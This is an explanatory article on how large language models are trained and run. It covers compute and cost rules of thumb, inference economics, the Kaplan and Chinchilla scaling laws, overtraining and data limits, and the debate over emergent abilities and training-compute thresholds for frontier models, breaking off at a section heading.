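# Large language models as frontier systems: how training scale and inference cost came to shape the debate on AI risk

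## What a large language model is, and what it takes to train and run one

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs, as do most coding assistants and automated agents. Nearly all LLMs use the transformer, a neural-network design that Google researchers published in 2017. A developer builds the model once, in a training phase that can occupy thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. After that, every question a user asks requires further computation, which also costs money.

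The costs of training and running a large language model have both come to matter outside the industry. From about 2020, researchers, and later lawmakers, used the size of the training run as a rough indicator of how capable and how dangerous a model might be. Since late 2024, a growing part of a system's ability has come from computation done while it runs, and people now disagree about whether the size of the training run is still a useful indicator. Much of that disagreement depends on simple, approximate calculations.

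### From text to a trained model

A model handles text as tokens, units that are often shorter than a word. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each piece with a number. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its collection of 16.2 billion words came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens a word.

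The network consists of parameters, which are adjustable numbers stored mostly in large matrices. It converts each input token into a list of numbers, successive layers multiply that list by their matrices, and the last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Before training, the parameters are random, so the probabilities are useless for predicting text.

Pretraining sets the model's parameters using a very large body of text. The training program compares the model's prediction with the token that actually follows, then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. The error, called the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token, so it is about 0.7 if the model gave it one chance in two and 4.6 if one in a hundred. Scaling laws, the fitted formulas that Kaplan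 and colleagues made prominent, describe how this loss falls as parameters, data and computation grow. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) explains that one training pass over a passage of n tokens yields n predictions at once, since the text already contains every right answer.

A model that has only been pretrained continues documents but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training teaches it to do so. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of models released with their data and code as well as their parameters, describes the stages in unusual detail. The team pretrained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and code, then on a smaller set rich in mathematics and programming, and then on long documents. Post-training began with prompts paired with good responses, which the model learned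 to reproduce, and continued with pairs of better and worse responses. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own attempts at problems, a checking procedure scored them, and the training program made the high-scoring attempts more probable.

The result was a reasoning model, which produces a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the pretrained 32B model scored 43.8 and the final reasoning version scored 96.2. The two figures come from different test suites, so the gap is not an exact measure of what post-training added, but test conditions alone are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

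Inference, the running of a trained model, differs from training in two ways. The parameters stay fixed, whatever the user types, and the model produces its answer one token at a time. The model computes probabilities for the next token, the software picks one and appends it to the text, and the whole network runs again on the longer text. An answer of 500 tokens takes about 500 runs in sequence, whereas training can process the same 500 tokens in a single pass.

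### Two rules of thumb

Engineers count this work in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single addition or multiplication. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. Running the network forward over one token takes about 2N FLOP, or two per parameter, because almost every parameter is an entry in a matrix, and the chip multiplies that entry by one incoming number and adds the product to a running sum.

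Training adds a backward pass, which works out how a small change in each parameter would have changed the loss. *CWM* (2025), a report on a code-writing model, gives the short derivation. For every matrix the backward pass must compute one gradient with respect to the weights and another with respect to the layer's inputs, because the layer before it needs the second in order to continue the calculation. Each of these costs about as much as the forward pass. So the backward pass takes 4N, the two passes together take 6N per token, and over a whole training run

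training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

inference compute ≈ 2 × N for each token read or written.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) counts the operations in full and also assumes that the backward pass takes twice as much compute as the forward pass. It calls 6ND the common approximation of the total.

The approximation leaves out work that grows with the length of the text. In a transformer, each token also draws on the tokens before it, through a mechanism called attention. Kaplan and colleagues put this extra work at 2 × layers × context length × width per token, where width is the length of the list of numbers that stands for each token. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, ignored this term because it typically came to less than a tenth of the total. That remains reasonable for texts of a few thousand tokens. In a model with 83 layers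 and a width of 10,000, which has about 100 billion parameters by Kaplan and colleagues' formula, attention adds 7% to the 2N figure at a context of 8,192 tokens and doubles it at 120,000. Developers therefore limit attention for long texts. In three of every four layers of Olmo 3, for example, a token can draw only on the nearest 4,096 tokens.

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and for these models N in the rules counts only the active parameters. In such a "mixture of experts", the layers contain many parallel blocks, and a small routing network sends each token to a few of them. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, gives the figures for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model of December 2024, as 671 billion parameters in total and 37 billion active ones. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the active count gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using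 the total would give a figure eighteen times too high.

### A worked example

For a model with 100 billion active parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, the rule gives 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the run takes 1.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 4.2 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, it costs $8.3 million. Ten thousand chips would finish in a little over seventeen days. On the same assumptions, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million and one of 10^26 about $139 million.

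*Olmo 3* and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) also use the example's $2 rate in their own estimates. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) says that cloud prices probably overstate what leading developers pay, since most of them own their chips or rent on private terms. The example also assumes that the chips do useful work at about 40% of their peak speed, which for Nvidia's H100 and GH200 is nominally 989 × 10^12 operations a second at the usual 16-bit precision. The Olmo team measured 41% on its 32-billion-parameter model. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), from a Swiss public project, reports between 195 and 325 × 10^12 operations a second per chip for its 70-billion-parameter model during the main training stages, on a supercomputer where a power cap keeps the chips from reaching their peak.

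As a second check, the table takes complete runs and divides 6ND by the chip-hours each project used. The hours for DeepSeek-V3 and Olmo 3 cover the main pretraining stage. The hours for the first Apertus model, which *Apertus* (2025) documents, are the approximate total given in *Buy versus Build an LLM*.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | 6ND (FLOP) | Chip-hours | Useful FLOP per second per chip |
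|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 100 billion | 10 trillion | 6.0 × 10^24 | 4.2 million | 4.0 × 10^14 (assumed) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2.66 million | 3.4 × 10^14 |
| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | about 6 million | 2.9 × 10^14 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | 1.1 × 10^24 | 0.98 million | 3.0 × 10^14 |

All three real runs were slower than the assumed speed, by 14 to 27%. Crashes and restarts explain some of the shortfall for Olmo 3. At the team's measured rate of 1,960 tokens per second per chip, training on 5.5 trillion tokens should have taken about 780,000 chip-hours, but it took 980,000. At 3 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, the worked example would cost $11 million. The round numbers are therefore somewhat optimistic, but an error of a third matters little when the models under discussion differ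 in training compute by factors of ten or more.

Running the same model takes 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so processing thirty trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the same as the training run. Setting 2N × T equal to 6N × D gives T = 3D, so a model of any size will have used as much compute in service as in pretraining once it has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. A hypothetical service with ten million daily users, each accounting for 10,000 tokens of prompts and answers a day, would process thirty trillion tokens in 300 days.

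Training is a one-off cost, so the $8.3 million is the same whether the model serves a hundred people or a hundred million. Inference is a recurring cost that depends on how much the model is used and continues for as long as it is in service. Erdil (2025) wrote in *Inference economics of language models* that cumulative inference costs had by then become comparable to the initial cost of training, and in some cases larger.

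### Why running a model costs more than the rule suggests

If inference chips also did 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, each would process 2,000 tokens a second on the example model, and a million tokens would cost 28 cents. Real services charge much more than this calculation predicts. Erdil cites 2024 prices from one of the fastest providers of 90 cents per million tokens for Meta's Llama 3 70B and 20 cents for the 8-billion-parameter version. The same calculation gives about 19 cents and 2 cents. Erdil estimated the mark-up over chip rental at less than a factor of two, so profit does not explain much of the gap, which arises because the chips do far less arithmetic per second than they do in training.

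Part of the explanation is that reading a prompt and writing an answer use the chips differently. In the reading phase, called prefill, all the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the chips can process them in parallel, much as in training. In the writing phase, called decode, the model has to produce its answer one token at a time. Pope, Douglas and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference*, measured both phases on PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, running on 64 of Google's own chips. Tuned for quick responses, the system read a prompt of 2,048 tokens in 0.29 seconds and took 1.82 seconds to write 64 tokens. It reached 43% of peak arithmetic speed while reading and 14% while writing. Tuned for volume, it reached 76% and 33%.

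Price lists show a similar split between input and output. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), compiled from vendors' pages, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon at $3 and $15. Companies also set prices for commercial reasons, so the five-to-one ratio does not measure the difference in cost, but it is consistent with the engineering reasons to expect output to cost more.

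Decode is slow because of memory traffic. To produce one token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from its memory, and for a single user it does only two operations with each parameter before the next step fetches them all again. Erdil writes the time per step as the larger of two quantities:

time per step = max( p × N / B , 2 × N × b / C )

Here p is the number of bytes per parameter, B the number of bytes the memory delivers per second, b the number of requests the chip serves together, and C its arithmetic speed. The example model occupies 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. With memory that delivers 3.3 × 10^12 bytes per second and a peak of 10^15 operations per second, roughly the specification of an H100, fetching the parameters takes 61 milliseconds and the arithmetic for one request takes 0.2 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.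 (A model of this size needs several chips, but splitting it shortens both times by the same factor.)

Providers avoid most of that waste by batching, which means running many users' requests through the network together so that one fetch serves them all. The two quantities in the formula become equal at b = pC/2B, about 300 requests for this chip. Below that number, the cost per token rises almost in proportion as the batch shrinks. Above it, each user waits longer and the cost per token doesn't fall. Pope and colleagues found that PaLM's cost per token was lowest at batches above about 512, and that smaller batches could cut the minimum delay to a third but cost more per token. The same model is therefore much cheaper to run for a customer whose job can wait for a full batch than for one who wants an instant reply when few others are sending requests.

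Long conversations are more expensive to serve because they need a lot of memory. To avoid recomputing its work on earlier text at every step, the software stores intermediate results for each token, called keys and values, in a KV cache. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026) gives the cache's size as 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens. For a typical 70-billion-parameter model, this is about 320 KiB per token, or 40 GiB for a prompt of 128,000 tokens, according to *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a survey of cache management. Three hundred such conversations at once would need around 12,000 GiB, about ninety times the space of the model itself. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that batching does not help with this part of the work, because each conversation has its own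 cache, which the chip must read again at each step. The work therefore stays limited by memory however many users share the machine. A stored cache can still save money when the same text is sent again. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for input that Fable 5.2 has already processed and stored, compared with the usual $8.

Engineers can also reduce the amount of data read from memory. Storing each parameter in one byte instead of two cut PaLM's fastest time per token from 36.9 to 28.5 milliseconds. Models that use only some of their parameters for each token can reduce memory reads further. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, whose parameters anyone can download, has about 120 billion parameters and uses 5 billion per token, so by the 2N rule it needs very little arithmetic. But the chips must still hold all 120 billion, and in a large batch different tokens go to different experts,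 so most of the parameters are fetched during each step anyway. The saving in hardware is therefore smaller than the active parameter count suggests.

### The final run and everything around it

The $8.3 million in the worked example covers only one successful training run. Published figures often have the same limit. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* puts the model's training at 2.788 million chip-hours and $5.576 million, and states that this excludes earlier research and test runs on architectures, algorithms and data. Many readers mistook the dollar figure for the full cost of building such a model from scratch.

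*Olmo 3* gives a better view of what a run involves, because it reports elapsed time. Training the 32B reasoning model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100s, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per H100-hour. Pretraining and its follow-up stages took 47 of those days. Post-training took the other nine, partly because the team repeated stages with different settings, including four learning rates for the training on examples. The team also lost at least a day of reinforcement learning to unstable machines. After the release, it continued the best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips. Before training the 32B model, the team had worked out its recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, which it then applied quickly to the large one.

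Reinforcement learning also fits the 6ND rule badly. The model has to generate attempts before it can learn from them, so part of this stage is inference, which produces tokens slowly, one at a time. Post-training took only 5,000 chip-hours for DeepSeek-V3, less than 0.2% of its total. For MiniMax-M1, another Chinese model, *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists about 258,000 chip-hours for reinforcement learning alone, costing $0.53 million.

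The large companies spend more on compute for experiments than for final training runs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, compared reports of OpenAI's total compute spending in 2024 with its own estimates for the final training runs of models OpenAI released between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. It concluded that most of the research and development compute had gone into experiments. It later found that final runs were also a small share of this spending at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. These are shares of money, and the shares of FLOP may differ. Epoch AI notes that experiments use chips less fully than final runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs, so a dollar spent on experiments probably buys fewer operations.

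*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* added up the cost of chips, energy and research staff over the whole development of several leading models. Staff made up 29 to 49% of the total with company shares included, and 19 to 33% without them. Without the shares, chips made up 61 to 76% and energy only 2 to 7%. Epoch AI infers from press reports that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025 on research, staff and serving customers, which is more than a thousand times the cost of the training run in the worked example.

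### Two meanings of "frontier model"

The term "frontier model" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. In everyday use, it means a general-purpose model at or near the best that exists at the time. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (December 2026) uses "frontier" in roughly this way. The study found that weekly requests to OpenAI's large reasoning models rose 3.5-fold per active business user between April and November, while requests to all models rose 1.4-fold.

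At the start of December 2026, the models with the best claim to be at the frontier are Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, and Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November. Claude Mythos 5.2 belongs with them because it is the same underlying model as Fable with fewer safeguards. Anthropic offers it only to organisations it has vetted. In mid-November the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported that Neon scored 61, Astra 62 and Fable 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many tests into one number. Astra and Fable were level on a similar composite, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The order also changes with the task. In Anthropic's own results, another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored higher than Fable on a test of office automation.

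Few companies belong to this group. Amar Ujala's Hindi-language tally, *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), lists twelve models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in the six weeks to 18 November, and 44 since the start of the year.

The other meaning is based on a fixed amount of training compute, which some laws and policies since 2023 use to define the models they cover. The best-known thresholds are 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. The worked example falls below both, but it would cross the lower one with 16.7 trillion training tokens instead of 10 trillion. A compute threshold is practical because a developer can calculate the figure before the run begins, and the result does not depend on which tests are used. A model that crossed the threshold three years ago is still above it, however many better models have appeared since, and a newer model that does more with less training may stay below it.

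The training compute figure also doesn't include the computation a model uses at inference. Fable scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index at its maximum effort setting, which lets it compute longest before it answers. Zvi pointed out in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable scores 62 at the next setting down, which ties it with Astra. Fable's training compute is the same at both settings.

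## 2020 to early 2023: scaling laws make the case for larger training runs

The scaling laws that OpenAI researchers published in 2020 gave companies a reason to pay for larger training runs. They also gave people worried about AI risk a reason to watch those runs, because the laws predicted a model's average error but not what it would be able to do.

### The first scaling laws

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers on WebText2, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, leaving out the tables that convert tokens into numbers, and their datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. They also varied the depth and width of the network, the length of text it could draw on, and the number of tokens it processed between updates. The loss on held-back text followed a power law in each of three quantities, as long as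 the other two were plentiful:

L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076 for parameters

L = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095 for training tokens

L = (2.7 × 10^28 / C)^0.050 for training compute in FLOP, divided in the best way between N and D

Under a power law, every doubling lowers the loss by the same proportion. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^-0.076, or 0.95, and using ten times the compute cuts it by 11%. These gains are small, but the trends held over more than six orders of magnitude and showed no sign of flattening at the upper end. The layout of the network mattered much less, and a model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of one with 48 narrower layers. A developer could therefore train a series of small models, fit the curve, and estimate the loss of a much larger run before paying for it.

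Kaplan and colleagues also used these experiments to work out how best to spend a fixed amount of compute, C. They found that the best model size grew as C^0.73 and the data as C^0.27, so a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about 5.4 times larger on only 1.9 times as much text. Training should also stop early, when the loss was still about 10% above the level the model would eventually reach. Compared with training a smaller model to within 2% of its final loss, this took 2.7 times as many parameters but 65% less compute to reach the same loss. They wrote, "Big models may be more important than big data." They also saw that their trends could not all continue, because the loss predicted from compute would eventually fall below what the slowly growing dataset allowed. They estimated that this would happen at around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or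 take a factor of ten.

Four months later, OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* described GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as the largest model in the scaling study. Training it on 300 billion tokens took about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP. OpenAI also trained seven smaller versions, starting at 125 million parameters, to see how size affected performance.

The main test was whether a model could pick up a task from its prompt, with no further training. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly from an instruction alone, 68.0% with one worked example in the prompt and 71.2% with several. With several examples, it matched or beat systems trained specially for the task under the same conditions. Averaged across 42 benchmarks, the benefit of examples tended to grow with model size, though OpenAI warned against treating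 the average as a rigorous measure. GPT-3 still did poorly on some reading tests and at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Some test questions may have been in its training data, so OpenAI left out or flagged the results that this could have inflated.

Other developers took the same approach. Gopher, from Google's DeepMind, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens. Models tripled in size in two years while the amount of training text stayed about the same.

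### Chinchilla and the balance between size and data

In 2022 DeepMind researchers concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that these models were too large for the compute used to train them. The researchers trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They used three methods to estimate the best way to divide a compute budget between model size and training data.

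They first trained models of many sizes, each for four different lengths of time, and noted which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. They then fixed the compute at nine levels, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and varied the size of the model within each. Models that were too small had too little capacity, and models that were too large saw too little text, so the loss traced a valley with the best size at the bottom. Finally, they fitted a single formula to all the end-of-run losses:

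L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict text. The second term is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on a limited amount of text.

The best N and D follow from this formula with some calculus. Since compute is about 6ND, a budget of C fixes D at C/6N, and the loss depends only on N:

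L = E + A / N^α + B × (6N / C)^β

At the lowest point, the derivative with respect to N is zero, which gives

α × A / N^α = β × B / D^β

In other words, the developer has the balance right when 1% more parameters would reduce the loss by as much as 1% more tokens. Solving for the two quantities gives

N = G × (C / 6)^(β / (α + β))

D = (1 / G) × (C / 6)^(α / (α + β))

where G = (αA / βB)^(1 / (α + β)).

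Because α and β are similar, the exponents for parameters and tokens are both close to a half. The fitted formula gave 0.46 and 0.54, the valleys gave 0.49 and 0.51, and the comparison of runs gave 0.50 for each. With ten times the compute, the model should therefore be about three times larger and trained on about three times as much text.

DeepMind traced part of its disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. Developers lower it gradually during a run, and a model does best when the decline ends at about the same time as the training data runs out. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run. The loss partway through a long schedule is higher than a run planned for that length would reach, so they underestimated how well short runs could do. The error was greatest at small budgets, which made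 the best model size appear to rise more steeply with compute than it does. Most of their models were also much smaller than DeepMind's. For a budget of 10^21 FLOP, the 2020 analysis recommended 4.7 billion parameters and DeepMind's recommended 2.9 billion. DeepMind trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one had the lower loss.

The larger test was Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. By the 6ND rule, training Chinchilla took 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP and training Gopher took 5.0 × 10^23. DeepMind treated the budgets as equal, since its more detailed counts for Gopher ran from 5.8 to 6.3 × 10^23. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. It also beat the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing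 model on most of the tests they shared. Chinchilla needed a quarter of Gopher's compute to process each token.

The comparison was imperfect because Chinchilla used a different optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into parameter updates, and this had improved results in DeepMind's own small-scale tests. DeepMind also had only these two comparable large-scale runs. Still, the optimiser is unlikely to explain why a model a quarter of the size outperformed the larger one so consistently.

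One of the three estimates contained a mistake. At Gopher's budget, the fitted formula recommended 40 billion parameters, while the comparison of runs recommended 67 billion. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the colours and positions of dots in one of DeepMind's charts. The formula with its published constants fitted those points poorly. DeepMind had also reported that the exponent for model size lay between 0.454 and 0.455, a precision that would have required about 600,000 training runs. DeepMind's fitting program had averaged the errors over runs instead of adding them, so it stopped before it reached the best fit. One of DeepMind's lead authors confirmed this. The published constants were also rounded too heavily. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 changes the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset.

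The corrected constants are E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. At Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, the equations above give 72 billion parameters and 1.33 trillion tokens, which almost exactly matches the model DeepMind had built. The correction therefore supported the practical advice, usually shortened to 20 tokens per parameter. The constants are still uncertain, and the standard error for B is more than half its value.

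The corrected formula predicts a loss of 2.00 for Gopher, of which 0.05 comes from the model's limited size and 0.13 from its limited training data. For Chinchilla, it predicts 1.97, with about 0.08 from each. Chinchilla's predicted loss is less than 0.03 lower than Gopher's, but it scored almost eight points higher on MMLU, so a small improvement in loss can matter a great deal to users.

Later work has mostly refined the Chinchilla formula. Besiroglu and colleagues cite one replication that found the best ratio of training tokens to parameters depends on the data, and is lower for better text. *Skaling* (2026) tested the formula on a large published set of training runs. The formula accounted for 99.5% of the variation in loss, but its error was about three times larger on distant extrapolations than on runs within the fitted range. Developers use scaling laws to make such extrapolations,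 so they can plan the next run less accurately than the close fit to past runs suggests.

### Why developers train past the optimum

The Chinchilla rule minimizes loss for a given training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. In *LLaMA*, published in early 2023, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues at Meta argued that a developer with many users should prefer a smaller model trained for longer, because it costs less to run, even if a larger one would reach the same quality with less training. DeepMind's analysis suggested training a 10-billion-parameter model on about 200 billion tokens, but Meta's 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after a trillion.

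| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute, 6ND | Compute per token served, 2N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^11 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10^23 | 5.6 × 10^11 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10^23 | 1.4 × 10^11 |
| LLaMA 65B | 65.2 billion | 1.4 trillion | 21 | 5.5 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^11 |
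| LLaMA 13B | 13 billion | 1 trillion | 77 | 7.8 × 10^22 | 2.6 × 10^10 |
| LLaMA 7B | 6.7 billion | 1 trillion | 149 | 4.0 × 10^22 | 1.3 × 10^10 |

The largest LLaMA model was trained at close to the Chinchilla ratio of text to parameters, and the smaller ones used much more text per parameter. The 13-billion-parameter version outperformed GPT-3 on most benchmarks with a quarter of the training compute, and it could run on a single chip. The extra text per parameter probably explains only part of this result, because the corrected Chinchilla formula predicts a slightly higher loss for LLaMA 13B than for GPT-3 (2.05 against 2.01). The formula is only a rough guide here, since it was fitted to DeepMind's data and methods, but it suggests that Meta also gained from better data or from transformer improvements it had adopted since 2020.

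Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, turned the inference argument into a calculation. They looked for the model size and amount of training data that would minimise the combined cost of training and use, for a given quality and a given level of demand. In FLOP, with T tokens processed in service, that combined cost is

6ND + 2NT

They concluded that a developer expecting around a billion requests should train a smaller model for longer than the Chinchilla rule advises.

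Under the corrected formula, a model with 35 billion parameters, half the size of Chinchilla, should reach the same loss if it trains on 3.6 trillion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion. Training then takes 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP, or 30% more, but each token processed in service takes half as much compute. The smaller model uses less compute overall once it has processed about 2.5 trillion tokens in service. A service with ten million daily users and 10,000 tokens per user per day would get there in 25 days. After 300 days, the developer would have used 40% less compute in total.

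By the same formula, a model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters could never match Chinchilla, however much text it was trained on, because the penalty for its size alone would be too large. Sardana and colleagues also trained 47 models to check their results, some on as many as 10,000 tokens per parameter, and quality kept improving even at that extreme. But formulas fitted only to runs with ordinary ratios of tokens to parameters overestimated how much the extra tokens would help, so the 3.6 trillion tokens in the example may be too few.

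Developers now routinely exceed the Chinchilla ratio. Olmo 3 32B was trained on about 170 tokens per parameter and the first Apertus 70B on about 210. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models far above the ratio as deliberately overtrained to make them cheap to run. This made the number of parameters a poor guide for outsiders trying to judge a model's ability. Training compute was a better guide, but two equally good models can now differ in training compute because one developer expected more users.

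### Running out of text

In 2020, the advice was to spend extra compute mostly on larger models, which required little additional text. DeepMind's Chinchilla analysis changed that, projecting that a compute-optimal model with a trillion parameters would need 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters would need 216 trillion. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) points out that text on the web grows roughly linearly while training compute grows exponentially, and concludes that data will be the main constraint. The shortage is worst for high-quality code, mathematics, medical text and languages other than English.

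The amount of training compute a developer can use before running out of data depends on how many tokens it trains on per parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter, a collection of 15 trillion tokens is enough to train a model of 750 billion parameters without repetition, using about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer who wants a model that is cheaper to serve might overtrain a smaller one on 200 tokens per parameter. That would use up the same collection on a model of 75 billion parameters and about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the training compute.

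The obvious remedy is to use the same text more than once. Earlier developers had done this to a limited extent. Chinchilla's training run, for instance, used Wikipedia 3.4 times, but used the web pages that made up the largest share of its training text only 1.24 times. According to *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), Muennighoff and colleagues studied repetition systematically in 2023 and found that up to about four passes over the data did almost no harm, that more passes brought useful gains until roughly the sixteenth, and that the benefit ended at around forty. If repeated tokens were as good as new ones, four passes over the 15 trillion tokens would support a model four times as large trained on four times as many tokens, which would take sixteen times the compute, or about 10^27 FLOP.

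Work in 2026 made this look somewhat optimistic. The earlier formulas assumed that each further pass is worth a fixed fraction of the one before, so repetition eventually stops helping but never does harm. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that the loss began to rise when the same data was repeated too many times. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains that repeated text still teaches the model something but also leads to overfitting, in which the model learns its training examples too closely and does worse on new text. The harm from overfitting grows faster than the number of repetitions, and it is greater for larger models and smaller datasets. A result from small models may therefore overstate how often a very large one can reuse its data.

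Developers can also add synthetic data, which existing models generate. Researchers have tried textbook-style material and rephrased web pages as alternatives to repeating existing text. The supply of text therefore depends partly on compute. The limit on data is less fixed than the projections of 2022 implied, but getting past it means either accepting lower quality or spending more money.

### Predictable error, unpredictable abilities

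One of the first arguments that large training runs needed special attention also started from the scaling laws. Kaplan and colleagues had already warned that smooth improvement in the loss might hide "seemingly qualitative changes in capability". *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) built a policy argument on the same contrast. Developers can predict a larger model's overall loss quite well and can expect the model to be more useful, so they have a strong incentive to build and release it. But they cannot predict which specific abilities it will have, what people will ask of it or how it will respond.

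This argument rested on uncertainty and did not require evidence that the models of 2022 were dangerous. If nobody can list a model's abilities in advance, nobody can rule out harmful ones, and the uncertainty is greatest for models larger than any already examined. That made a very large training run a natural point at which to ask for extra caution. The argument's strength depends on whether abilities really are so hard to predict.

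*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave the main evidence that abilities can appear unpredictably as models grow. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a test of such an ability, models score no better than chance until they reach a certain size, and then scores rise steeply. Extrapolating from the small models would have predicted continued failure. The paper suggested that further scaling might produce more emergent abilities, which fitted the worry that a larger training run could produce a harmful skill without warning.

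In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied, in *Are emergent abilities of Large Language Models a mirage?*, that the jumps came largely from how researchers chose to score the tests. Suppose, for example, that an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right, and that the model's chance of getting each token right is independent of the others. A model with a 50% chance per token gets the full answer right 0.1% of the time. At 80% per token the figure is 11%, at 90% it is 35%, and at 99% it is 90%. As per-token accuracy improves steadily, the test score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. With partial credit for each correct token, the same models would show gradual progress.

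The reply weakens the idea that something abrupt happens inside a model at a certain size. It does less to settle the question of risk, because for many tasks the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters. A program meant to break into a computer either works or fails, and a model that gets most of the program's lines right is of limited use to an attacker. A society that watched only for working programs could still be surprised. The reply offers a possible way to get a warning, by measuring partial progress in smaller models and projecting it forward, but this works only if someone has already thought of the ability and has a test for it.

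Researchers have since had mixed success with such projections. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) says that reliably predicting performance on specific tasks is still a challenge, partly because different tasks improve with scale in different ways. Zhang, Jin and colleagues had better results with a more modest question in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026). They estimated the highest score that developers could typically reach with a given amount of pretraining compute, rather than the score of a particular model. They used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 and six established benchmarks. At 10^24 FLOP, for example, the estimate was 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on the hardest problems in the MATH set.

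When fitted to earlier generations of models and checked against later ones, these limits held up well on four of the six benchmarks, with an error of under 2% in coverage (the share of models falling within the predicted limit). This is good evidence that pretraining compute helps predict what a model can do, at least on existing tests. In mathematics, however, the best score for a given amount of pretraining compute kept rising from one generation to the next, so limits estimated from older models were too low for newer ones.

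## 2023 and 2024: training compute becomes the legal test for a frontier model

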